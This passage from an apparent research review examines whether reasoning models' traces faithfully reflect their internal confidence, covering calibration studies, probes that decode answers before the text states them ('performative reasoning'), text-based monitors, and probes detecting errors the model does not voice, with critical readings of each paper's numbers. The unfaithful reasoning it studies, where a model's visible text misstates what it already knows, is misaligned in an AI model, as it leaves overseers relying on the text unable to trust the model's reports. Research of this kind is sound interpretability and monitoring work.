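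Yoon and colleagues also tried extending finished reasoning traces by adding "Wait," and found that this didn't reliably improve calibration. Their result is compatible with Podolak and Verma's, who started from no reasoning and saw most of the improvement in the first few hundred tokens.

Podolak and Verma compared the stated percentage with semantic entropy, a measure based on repeated sampling. They sampled ten short answers without reasoning, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated

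H = −Σ p(g) · log p(g)

where p(g) is the share of answers in group g. If all ten agree, H is zero, and it rises as they spread over more groups. Ten short answers took about as many tokens as one 220-token trace, yet semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on all questions and the stated percentage only 0.72. On factual questions the gap was much smaller, at 0.89 against 0.84. So the variation between samples was informative before the model had reasoned at all, but very little of that information reached the number it stated.

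They conclude that the model has no hidden sense of its own uncertainty to report, and that it has to write out alternatives before it can summarise them. To test this, they gave GPT-4o-mini a trace and had it estimate how likely the model was to end with each candidate answer. The entropy of that estimate predicted errors about as well as the model's own percentage, with AUROCs of 0.841 and 0.851 for the longest traces. The text of a trace therefore contains useful evidence about whether the answer is right. But the two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they were far from interchangeable. The researchers also told GPT-4o-mini to include the correct answer when compiling the candidates, which may have helped its estimates. They didn't examine hidden states, so the test can't rule out a hidden signal that the model fails to express.

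### Token probabilities after reasoning

Stated confidence fell when models reasoned at length, but one internal measure rose. In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), who are not the DeepConf team, asked seven ordinary language models more than 15,000 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. Each model answered each question once directly and once after step-by-step reasoning. Confidence, measured as the probability of the chosen option's letter, was higher after reasoning.

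All seven models gave their chosen letter a higher average probability after reasoning. The increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones, so better accuracy can't explain it. Calibration error rose for five models, for example from 0.11 to 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B, and fell slightly for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. When the researchers kept only the questions on which a model chose the same option with and without reasoning, its error rose for all seven. Accuracy on these questions is the same under both prompts, so the increase must come from the probabilities.

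The likely reason is that once the reasoning has argued for option B, the letter B is almost certain to follow, which also makes prefix-conditioned resampling hard to interpret. The letter's probability still carries some information. In one of the researchers' examples, it was 94 per cent after a coherent but mistaken argument and over 99 per cent after correct reasoning.

Fu, Conde and colleagues prompted these models to reason rather than training them to, and didn't ask them how sure they were. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the finding that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately. It shows that reasoning can raise a token-based measure of confidence on the questions where a model should be less sure.

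### The matched checkpoints

Gani and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with versions fine-tuned on SYNTHETIC-1, two million traces that DeepSeek-R1 generated for mathematics and science problems. Each cell of the table gives the figure for the original model first, then the fine-tuned one.

| Model and dataset | Decisiveness | RCC | DeepConf | cMFG\*, RCC | cMFG\*, DeepConf |
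|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME | 0.793 → 0.634 | 0.882 → 0.881 | 0.775 → 0.842 | 0.819 → 0.694 | 0.781 → 0.664 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SuperGPQA | 0.804 → 0.463 | 0.841 → 0.888 | 0.739 → 0.787 | 0.821 → 0.529 | 0.797 → 0.602 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME | 0.974 → 0.750 | 0.943 → 0.927 | 0.964 → 0.874 | 0.914 → 0.783 | 0.900 → 0.767 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SuperGPQA | 0.959 → 0.584 | 0.911 → 0.925 | 0.909 → 0.822 | 0.884 → 0.642 | 0.854 → 0.682 |

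Reasoning training made both models express much less confidence, especially on SuperGPQA. Internal confidence changed far less, as RCC rose or stayed about the same, while DeepConf rose for Llama and fell by about 0.09 for Qwen. As a result, cMFG\* fell by between 0.12 and 0.29 in all eight comparisons. Responses also became longer, with the median rising from about 1,000 tokens to between 7,000 and 10,000, and contained more hesitation, self-questioning and correction.

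A model can score well on cMFG\* with constant wording, so the ordinary models' high scores are not good evidence that their wording followed their confidence. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's wording was almost always confident on SuperGPQA, with a decisiveness of 0.959. A model with completely confident wording at every step would score 0.885 if its traces' RCC averages ran from 0.77 to 1.0. Qwen scored 0.884, so uniformly decisive wording could account for its entire score.

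Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was less emphatic, but the same explanation could apply. Suppose its true decisiveness stayed at 0.804, RCC varied around 0.841 with a spread of 0.08, and the judge's errors were as large as on the long validation texts. Its average faithfulness would then be about 0.83, close to its actual cMFG\* of 0.821. Rank correlations would show whether the wording of either ordinary model followed its confidence at all, but Gani and colleagues don't publish them for these four models.

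The drop in faithfulness after training also comes mostly from a gap between average decisiveness and average confidence. On SuperGPQA, the tuned Llama's decisiveness is on average 0.425 below its RCC confidence, so its mean faithfulness couldn't exceed 0.575 even if its most confident steps were always the most confidently worded. The wording may therefore separate confident steps from doubtful ones as well as it did before training, or even better.

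The type of text changes too. An ordinary model's visible response presents a solution, while a reasoning trace is closer to rough work and contains questions that the judge may rate near zero. This is unlikely to explain the whole fall in the average rating. For the tuned Llama's average to fall from 0.804 to 0.463 this way, 45 per cent of its steps would need a rating of 0.05 if the rest still sounded as sure as before.

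The training method may matter more. Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's traces teaches a model to reproduce them, including "wait" and "maybe" where DeepSeek-R1 used them. Nothing in that process teaches the new model to use those words when it is uncertain itself. These pairs therefore test imitation of a reasoning model, and the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers.

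### Teachers, students and siblings

Imitation doesn't always lower the score. Gani and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-8B, which also learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, with its teacher and with Qwen3-8B, the reasoning model that Qwen's developers trained from the same base model. They measured internal confidence with DeepConf.

| Model | cMFG\*, HLE | cMFG\*, SuperGPQA | cMFG\*, LegalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
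| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.736 | 0.769 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.785 | 0.766 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.546 | not tested | 0.586 |

Qwen3-8B had very high DeepConf confidence but much more tentative wording. The distilled model had lower DeepConf confidence and more confident wording, so the two measures were much closer. Both are reasoning models from the same base, but their scores on HLE differ by 0.239, about as much as the biggest drops between the ordinary and reasoning-tuned checkpoints. How developers train a model to reason can apparently affect this score as much as whether they do.

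The student also differed from its teacher. DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate on both datasets they shared, but it sounded less sure and had lower DeepConf confidence. On SuperGPQA the two models' scores were almost equal, even though the student sounded surer and had higher DeepConf confidence. Gani and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use a small distilled model as a stand-in for its teacher when they study faithful calibration. That advice is sensible, but the comparison is imperfect. The full model ran in compressed form, and it may not be the release the student was distilled from, because the paper identifies the teacher as DeepSeek-R1-0528 but the tested model only as DeepSeek-R1.

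### How both results can hold

Reasoning training lowered the confidence that models expressed in both sets of experiments. This improved their results in Yoon and colleagues' comparison with accuracy, which was lower still, but worsened them in Gani and colleagues' comparison with token-based measures, which remained high.

The Llama figures for SuperGPQA illustrate this if we assume that both versions answer 40 per cent of the questions correctly and treat decisiveness as if it were a stated probability.

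| | Ordinary Llama | Reasoning-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed confidence | 0.804 | 0.463 |
| Distance from an accuracy of 0.40 | 0.404 | 0.063 |
| Distance from RCC confidence | 0.037 | 0.425 |

The same change in wording removes most of the overconfidence and most of the agreement with RCC. The second model would be better for a reader who wants to know whether to trust the answer.

The studies also measure different things. Stated confidence is a single judgement the model makes about its answer when asked at the end, while decisiveness is an average over every step of the trace. A model could therefore hedge throughout and still finish with "Almost certain". The two are connected, since removing the expressions of doubt from a trace made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B state higher confidence, but neither study measured both on the same traces.

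One experiment could test whether training a model to reason improves how it expresses confidence. Researchers would take an ordinary model and train two reasoning versions from it, one by imitating traces and the other by reinforcement learning. All three would answer the same factual and mathematical questions. The researchers would ask for a stated confidence only after the trace had ended, so that the request couldn't affect the trace's wording. For each question, they would record the decisiveness of the steps, DeepConf and RCC for the same steps, the stated confidence, and whether the answer was right. They would also sample twenty complete new answers.

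The most informative result would compare how well stated confidence and decisiveness each rank the questions by agreement among the new answers and by correctness. If reasoning training improved both rankings for stated confidence, the model would have become better at reporting its uncertainty. A drop in average confidence with no change in the rankings would mean only that the model had learned to express less confidence.

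## When the answer is readable in the activations before the trace states it

A trained probe predicts directly from a model's hidden states, unlike DeepConf, RCC and repeated sampling. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues from Harvard University and the AI interpretability company Goodfire trained probes to predict which answer a reasoning model would eventually give. On easy questions, the probes were usually right long before the text favoured any answer. The researchers call it performative reasoning when a model keeps writing as if it were working out the problem, although its answer can already be predicted with high confidence.

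Performative reasoning is a form of unfaithful wording in which the trace's decisiveness is lower than the model's internal confidence. Gani and colleagues found a mismatch in the same direction with DeepConf and RCC, but they compared wording and confidence step by step, whereas the probes estimate the probability of each possible final answer.

### Three ways to read an unfinished trace

The study tested the full DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU, and many of its questions need little more than recall. GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The researchers cut each trace at many points and used three methods to predict the letter the model would finally choose, whether or not it was correct.

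The first method is the probe. An ordinary linear probe looks at the hidden state of one token, and for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux it was right only 31.85 per cent of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace. Guessing would give about 28 per cent. An attention probe looks at all the tokens so far. In outline, it gives each token a weight and classifies the weighted average:

c = Σ αₜ · hₜ, where αₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σ exp(q · hₛ)

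Here hₜ is the hidden state of token t, q is a vector the probe learns, and the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens s up to the cut. This probe was right 87.98 per cent of the time, compared with 28.24 per cent for an identical probe trained on random labels, so the attention probe was not simply learning to answer the questions itself.

The linear probe failed because most tokens don't carry the final answer. The latest token may be a comma in a discussion of option C, while a few much earlier tokens hold information pointing to B. The attention probe can find those tokens, so its success shows that the information is somewhere in the hidden states, where the model could retrieve it, but not that the model represents its answer at every moment.

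The second method, forced answering, closes the reasoning section early, makes the model fill in its answer, and compares the probabilities of the four answer letters at that point. Unlike a probe, it uses the model's own output mechanism, but it interrupts the model in a way that doesn't happen in normal use.

For the third, a monitor model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, reads only the question and the partial text, then names the option the text seems to favour or replies "N/A". It is prompted not to solve the question and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. The probe has to pick a letter every time, so part of the early gap between the two comes from this difference.

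A monitor that could use its own knowledge would be a useful addition. On a question that most strong models get right, it could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer before the trace began. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can abstain from acting, includes a text-only baseline. Through the first three quarters of the reasoning, a probe predicted the model's decision with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68, statistically no better than the 0.631 from text alone. By the end, the probe's AUROC reached 0.976. Without the baseline, the early scores could have looked like evidence that the model was already forming a decision.

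### The performativity rate

Boppana and colleagues informally define performativity as the gap in accuracy between the probe (or forced answering) and the monitor. Their performativity rate measures how differently the two accuracies rise as the trace gets longer. They fit a smooth curve to each, calculate the slopes in bins of 5 per cent of the trace, and average the difference:

rate = |ΔProbe − ΔMonitor|

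| Model and dataset | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

If the slopes are per full trace and the monitor's is steeper throughout, the rate equals the gap between the probe's and the monitor's accuracy at the start minus the gap at the end. In an invented example, the probe's accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.98 and the monitor's from 0.35 to 0.95, so the gap shrinks from 0.45 to 0.03 and the rate is 0.42. The gap shrinks because the trace comes to reveal information that the probe could already read from the activations at the start.

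A constant gap between the probe and the monitor doesn't affect the rate, however. If the probe's accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.90 and the monitor's from 0.30 to 0.60, the rate would be zero, even though the text lagged behind the activations throughout. This limits what can be concluded from DeepSeek-R1's rate of 0.012. The paper says all three methods start near chance on GPQA-Diamond, but it also reports that the probe and the forced answer were both wrong only 40 per cent of the time at the start of reasoning. Two independent guesses among four options would both be wrong 56 per cent of the time. The low rate is good evidence that the text and the activations gained information at a similar pace on hard questions, but not that the activations contained nothing about the answer at the start.

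The contrast between easy and hard questions is also weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, whose rate on GPQA-Diamond is about half its rate on MMLU-Redux. The probes may explain some of this, because the researchers trained them on MMLU-Redux and applied them to GPQA-Diamond without retraining. Their average accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 67.77 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.74 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B. However, forced answering doesn't depend on that transfer, and it gives a similar rate.

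On MMLU-Redux, the final answer was easier to predict early in the trace for larger models. Average probe accuracy was 55 per cent for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, 64 per cent at 7 billion, 72 per cent at 14 billion, 73 per cent at 32 billion, and 88 per cent for the full DeepSeek-R1. The smallest model's probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. Boppana and colleagues suggest that a smaller model stores less knowledge and has to work out more of its answers in writing.

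That explanation is plausible, but the models differ in more than size. The four smaller ones are Qwen models that learned to reason by imitation, and most of the probes trained on the 14-billion-parameter model failed at nearly every layer, possibly because training was unstable. The gap between the probes and the monitor also closed faster in the full DeepSeek-R1 than in the smaller models, so the answer showed up sooner in DeepSeek-R1's text once reasoning was under way.

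### Calibration and stopping early

For DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence was well calibrated on both datasets. For GPT-OSS-120B it was well calibrated on MMLU-Redux but overconfident on GPQA-Diamond.

This lets a system end a trace as soon as the probe is confident enough and use the probe's prediction as the answer. DeepSeek-R1 kept 97 per cent of its original accuracy while using 68 per cent fewer tokens on MMLU-Redux, with a confidence threshold of 95 per cent, and half as many tokens on GPQA-Diamond, with a threshold of 80 per cent. A model that normally answered 90 per cent of questions correctly would, at 97 per cent of its original accuracy, answer 87.3 per cent correctly.

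The paper's abstract gives different savings, up to 80 per cent on MMLU-Redux and 30 per cent on GPQA-Diamond "with similar accuracy". Goodfire's web summary, *Reasoning Theater*, gives up to 68 per cent. The figures probably differ because the thresholds and the accepted loss of accuracy differ. By any of these figures, most of the reasoning on easy questions did little to improve average accuracy.

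### Hesitation in traces with a predictable answer

If a model's answer is predictable from the start, the hesitation in its trace might not reflect real uncertainty. To test this, Boppana and colleagues used Gemini to mark backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations in each trace. They then compared traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90 per cent or higher throughout with all the others. Of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU-Redux traces, 215 were in the high-confidence group.

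| Inflections per step, MMLU-Redux | Probe always at least 90% confident | All other traces |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| DeepSeek-R1, realisations | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| DeepSeek-R1, backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| DeepSeek-R1, all three | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, all three | 0.053 | 0.096 |

Inflections were about twice as common per step when the probe was less confident. The abstract makes a much stronger claim, that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate of 0.038 per step implies that roughly one in seven of its inflections came from the high-confidence group. The rest came from traces in which the probe's confidence was below 90 per cent at least once, and some of those may have stayed near 80 per cent without any large shift. It would be fair to say that inflections occur mostly in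 less predictable traces. As with the Yale study's correlations, difficulty alone could produce this pattern.

The timing is even less clear. The researchers defined a shift as a change of at least 20 percentage points in the leading option's probability between two steps, and looked for inflections within the next ten steps. For DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as in windows without one on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, inflections sometimes came before shifts and sometimes after, and the results changed substantially with the length of the window and the size of the shift. The study therefore doesn't establish that a model writes "wait" at the moment its likely answer changes.

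### Hesitation after the answer has settled

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point at which a trace settles on its answer. They studied gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on four datasets, most of which require open answers such as numbers. After each sentence they cut off the trace, made the model answer, and recorded the probability pᵢ of the most likely first token. The sentence with the largest increase in this probability is the commitment boundary:

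i\* = the sentence i with the largest pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

In gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so a single sentence usually accounted for most of the change. Macar and colleagues saw a gradual rise when they sampled complete continuations for hinted questions. The two results may be compatible, because the tasks differ and a forced answer can switch abruptly even if freely written continuations still vary.

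Gemma 4 reached the boundary after 13 to 23 per cent of the reasoning tokens, depending on the dataset, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent. After the boundary, the forced answer's probability stayed above the midpoint between its value without reasoning and its value with the full trace. Scalena and colleagues call the remaining text epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no influence on the answer.

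To see whether hesitation stops at that point, they counted sentences with a word such as "wait", "but" or "check" among their first three. These openings were about equally common before and after the boundary. Only "let's" was somewhat more common before it, and only in two of the three models. A "wait" in the middle of a trace therefore doesn't show whether the answer is still undecided.

This is compatible with the twofold difference in *Reasoning Theater*, because one study compares different traces and the other compares two parts of the same trace. A model may hesitate more on a hard question both before and after it settles on an answer. The amount of hesitation would then be related to the question's difficulty, but its position would be little help in telling when the model stopped changing its answer. The studies also count different things, since Gemini was told to mark only real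 changes of course, while the later study counted words.

Both accounts of text that doesn't affect the answer can also be right. Suppose a trace says "so the answer is 12" halfway through and then checks the calculation three times. The checks may be epiphenomenal, but the trace isn't performative at that point because it has already stated the answer. This may be why DeepSeek-R1 has almost no performativity on GPQA-Diamond, while the models in the later study settled on their answers to the same benchmark well before the end.

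Boppana and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the question, while Scalena and colleagues find that the position of the boundary depends mainly on the model family. But Scalena and colleagues excluded every trace where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, or where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. This removed most of the easy recall questions on which performative reasoning was strongest, so their comparison provides little evidence about how easy and hard questions differ.

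Their claim that the later text has no influence is also too strong. That text rarely changes the answer as normally written, but errors in it can. In an experiment with gpt-oss-20b on the 2025 AIME problems, they changed some of the numbers in a trace by up to 5 and then forced an answer. The model kept its answer in 95 per cent of runs when they changed 20 per cent of the numbers after the boundary, but in only 72 per cent when they changed half. The same changes before the boundary had a larger effect. The model then kept its answer in 61 and 27 per cent of runs respectively, although in that condition they also removed the rest of the trace.

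### From "decodable" to "believed"

A confident, well-calibrated probe doesn't establish that the model has settled on an answer, although Boppana and colleagues describe their probes as tracking the model's beliefs. A probe might give its preferred option a probability of 0.9 on each of ten questions before reasoning begins. It would be perfectly calibrated if the model always ended with that option on nine of the questions and never on the tenth. The answers would then already be fixed, and the probe would be unable to identify the exception. It would also be perfectly calibrated if the model chose the preferred option in nine traces out of ten on every question, in which case each answer would still be open.

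Researchers could tell these cases apart by sampling many complete traces from the same starting point. Boppana and colleagues note that resampling can require too much compute to be practical for models of this size, and they rely on the probe and forced answering.

The problem shows in one of their own examples, where DeepSeek-R1 has to say what a line of Python 3 code prints. The probe first predicts the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rises to 90 per cent as the model goes through the options. At step 38 the trace mentions the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switch to another answer. The researchers present this as genuine reasoning, and it is, but it also means that the answer was not yet settled when the probe's confidence reached 90 per cent. In their example of performative reasoning, a question about the term "New World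 Order", the probe stays above 90 per cent throughout, while the model writes that it needs to recall the term and goes through all four options three times. Early in the two traces, the probe's confidence alone would not have shown which answer would last.

A model's answer can also be nearly perfectly decodable before it reasons, yet change if the reasoning text argues for another. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, probed five ordinary instruction-following models just before they began to reason. On questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, the probes predicted the final answer with an AUROC of at least 0.988. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed only 2 to 14 per cent of the answers, but replacing it with a subtly wrong argument changed 52 to 78 per cent.

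Cox and colleagues also pushed the hidden states in the direction the probe had found. In the ordinary models, this often flipped the answer. In gpt-oss-20b, the one reasoning model they tested, it had a negligible effect, even on the anachronism questions, where the probe's AUROC was above 0.9. The intervention may have been unsuited to that model, or a reasoning model's hidden states before it starts reasoning may predict its answer without determining it.

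A probe may also succeed because it detects a word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on artificial puzzles with several named candidates. Just before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate 96.6 per cent of the time. A probe for the final answer, applied to the same hidden states, was right 22.1 per cent of the time, close to its chance level of 18.6 per cent. Near the conclusion, accuracy for the final answer was 18.2 per cent sixteen tokens before the model wrote that answer and 85.7 per cent one token before.

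However, upcoming words can't explain all of the early results on MMLU. Han and colleagues repeated the comparison on MMLU questions using Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, with an attention probe over the whole trace so far. This time the final answer was much easier to read than the next option mentioned, with accuracy 63 percentage points above the baseline for the final answer and 23 points above for the next option. Even before the trace had mentioned any option by letter, the probe for the final answer was 40 points above its baseline. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8 per cent of the time and the correct one 11.5 per cent, so it was reading the model's likely choice and not just the correct answer. This is good independent support for the finding that final answers on MMLU can be readable early, but the puzzles and MMLU differ in too many ways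 to show why the results reversed.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes tasks where the model often would not yet give the answer that can be decoded from its activations. When the researchers asked for the answer directly at different points in the reasoning, it changed substantially and usually became stably correct only near the end. On MMLU-Redux, by contrast, DeepSeek-R1's forced answers were accurate from the start, as were the probe's predictions. When the two disagreed early in a trace, the forced answer more often matched the final answer. The evidence is therefore strong that DeepSeek-R1 can produce its eventual answer to many easy questions before it starts to reason, but weaker that the answer is already fixed at that point.

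### What four options leave out

When a question has four fixed options, a probe only has to predict a letter. It can't be used in the same way for a proof, an essay or a calculation with millions of possible results. Multiple choice also lets a model recognise an answer it might not have produced without the options, so answers may be readable early less often on open questions. Forced answers extend the evidence to numerical problems, but only for traces that needed reasoning to reach the answer.

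On a multiple-choice question, a model can also be sure which option to choose without being sure that the option is right. Suppose it can rule out A, C and D but has real doubts about B. It will almost certainly choose B, and a good probe will give B a probability of 0.95 from the start. If the trace contains "I'm not sure B is correct, but the others are worse", that sentence accurately describes the model's position, even though a comparison with the probe would count the doubt as performance.

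## Probes that detect errors and probabilities the text does not report

Researchers can train a probe to predict whether a model's answer is right, as well as which answer it will give. If the probe succeeds even when the model sounds equally sure of its right and wrong answers, the hidden states contain information that a reader of the text doesn't get. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gap between what a probe detects and the confidence the model expresses, and concludes that models detect their own errors but still express confidence in them. The paper's numbers support a weaker conclusion, particularly for reasoning models.

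### A probe for wrong answers

The probe reads one hidden state, the one for the last token of a finished solution, and turns it into a probability that the answer is wrong:

P(wrong) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w and b are numbers the probe learns, and σ converts any number into a probability. Yuan and colleagues trained the probe on 100 problems from MATH-500, a collection of competition mathematics. They compared it with other measures on another 200 problems, using Qwen2.5-3B, an ordinary instruction-following model.

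| Measure | AUROC for detecting wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Probe | 0.953 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.823 |
| Probability of the solution's text | 0.676 |
| Stated confidence | 0.674 |

The model stated its confidence by rating each answer from 1 to 5. Its ratings averaged 4.87 for correct solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. For 65 per cent of the wrong solutions, the model's rating was at least 4 while the probe put the chance of an error above 0.5. In one example, the model is asked how much milk 52 cows give in a week. It calculates the daily total correctly but multiplies it by 30 instead of 7. It rates its confidence at 5, while the probe's error score is 0.932.

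The model's ratings are clearly a poor guide to its errors, but the probe's 0.953 is less certain. Another table in the same paper gives the full-solution probe an AUROC of 0.800 for the same model, on 89 solutions, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. This affects a central claim by Yuan and colleagues, that a probe on the first step alone, which reached 0.787, achieves 98 per cent of full-trace performance. The percentage is correct if full-trace performance is 0.800, but would be about 83 per cent if it is 0.953.

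The paper covers nine models but gives results on separate test problems for only five. Of these, only Qwen2.5-3B has an AUROC above 0.9, and the other four range from 0.724 to 0.852. The AUROC of 0.977 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 comes from cross-validation on the 100 training problems, using the layer that gave the highest result. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the AUROC dropped from 0.918 in cross-validation to 0.724 on the test problems.

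The length limit may also have made errors easy to detect. The paper lists a 512-token limit for solutions, and the 72-billion-parameter model solved only 33 per cent of the problems, compared with 53 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter model. This suggests that many solutions were cut off. If solutions cut off before the answer were counted as wrong, the probe could do well by recognising unfinished text. The probe needed only ten training problems to reach an AUROC of 0.917, which would be consistent with its relying on such a simple feature. The paper doesn't report how many solutions reached the limit.

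### How much of the signal is missing from the text

Yuan and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which solutions would fail from the words of the first step alone. It uses how often each word occurs, giving more weight to rarer words. Its AUROC was 0.590, compared with 0.787 for the probe on the same step. The researchers call this difference evidence of "genuine concealment".

However, a classifier that counts words can't check arithmetic. Its input is almost the same for "260 × 7" and "260 × 30", but a reader who knows how many days are in a week will see the mistake. The hidden state at the end of the first step also carries information about the question, whereas the classifier's input was only the text of the step. Some of the gap may therefore come from the probe detecting hard questions.

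Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller gap in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, where they used a better text classifier. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in thinking mode on hard mathematics problems. Their classifier used eleven features of the whole trace, including how often the model backtracked and where its final answer appeared. It reached AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77 for the two models, while a probe reached 0.81 for both. The researchers had decided in advance that only a lead of 0.05 would count as evidence that the hidden states held extra information, and the probe's lead was smaller.

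This comparison has flaws too. For about half the traces, the researchers read the final step's hidden state from an earlier position, which may have made the probe less accurate. They also compared whole traces rather than first steps. But this comparison is the better guide to reasoning models, and it suggests that most of what a probe detects can also be found in the text.

### Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem

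A probe can have a high AUROC without detecting anything about a particular solution. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent of the time. A probe that recognises only whether a problem is easy or hard would have an AUROC of 0.90, but it could not tell a right solution from a wrong one for the same problem.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the AUROC into two parts:

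AUROC = λ · AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) · AUROC between problems

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both solutions are for the same problem. With one solution per problem, as in the test that gave 0.953, λ is zero and the result measures only how well the probe ranks different problems. Bulut also tested how well difficulty alone predicts correctness, using 192,315 traces by DeepSeek-R1. He predicted whether each trace was right using only the model's other attempts at the same problem. This gave an AUROC of 0.873, although 92 per cent of the problems had only one other attempt.

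To control for this, Yuan and colleagues generated five solutions to each of 50 problems, kept the problems with both right and wrong solutions, and compared the probe's error scores for the two groups of solutions. They report the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The last column of the table below converts d into the chance that a wrong solution has a higher error score than a right one, Φ(d/√2), assuming that both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation.

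| Model | Problems with both outcomes | Average error score, right | Average error score, wrong | d | Equivalent AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.278 | 0.481 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.154 | 0.391 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.454 | 0.502 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.363 | 0.561 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14 | not given | not given | −0.30 | 0.42 |

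The paper's text gives the effects as 0.55 to 0.83, which doesn't match its table. Three of the four ordinary models still show a moderate effect, so the probe seems to detect something about individual solutions. But the equivalent AUROC of 0.65 for Qwen2.5-3B is far below 0.953, and most of that higher figure probably reflects which problems are hard.

R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is the only reasoning model in the study, and it shows no significant effect (p = 0.447). If the minus sign means the same as in the other comparisons, its wrong solutions had slightly lower error scores than its right ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model was so accurate that too few problems had both right and wrong solutions, but it had 14 such problems, one more than Qwen2.5-7B. The sample is too small to rule out a real effect, though the model's AUROC of 0.852 across problems doesn't establish one. The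 paper also describes this model as trained by reinforcement learning, but it was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces.

Bulut studied the same model on a much larger scale, with 256 traces for each of 128 problems. A probe applied after four tokens had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong traces, its AUROC within problems was 0.496 and stayed close to chance at all ten points tested, up to 512 tokens. When he trained a probe on differences between attempts at the same problem, it reached 0.556 at best, and most of the signal came from three problems.

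Bulut's probe differed from the one Yuan and colleagues used, and errors may become detectable later in a long trace. But Yuan and colleagues claim that a model "knows" from the first step whether its reasoning will succeed, and they ran no same-problem control on first steps. Bulut's evidence suggests that an early probe mostly detects that the question is hard.

### Attempts to correct answers with the probe

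Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using the probe to improve answers and concluded that the error signal is "diagnostic, not causal". In one of them, the model wrote twelve solutions to each problem and the researchers kept the one with the lowest error score.

| How they chose among twelve solutions | Correct, Qwen2.5-3B | Correct, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56% | 72% |
| Lowest error score | 62% | 70% |
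| Most common answer | 75% | 75% |
| A correct one, if there was any | 88% | 91% |

This tests detection rather than causation, because the probe only has to identify a correct solution that already exists. If half of the twelve solutions were correct, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 within problems would almost always pick a correct one. The probe's poor results are further evidence that it mainly detects problem difficulty, which is the same for all twelve.

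The second attempt was to have the model revise its answers. Revising every answer lowered accuracy by three percentage points. Revising only the answers known to be wrong raised it by one point, so even a perfect error detector would have helped these models very little through revision.

The other two attempts changed the hidden states directly. As the model wrote, Yuan and colleagues subtracted the direction the probe had found, which changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 points. They also blended hidden states from a correct solution into those of a new one. Blending them equally cut Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 65 per cent to zero, probably because hidden states from one text don't fit the words of another. We can learn little from this drop about whether the model uses an error signal.

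In the blending experiment, subtracting the error direction raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 33 to 47 per cent, contrary to the summary that everything failed. The published percentages for this model are consistent with 15 trials. If there were 15, the improvement is two answers, which is too few to show whether the method works.

### Planted errors that models don't mention

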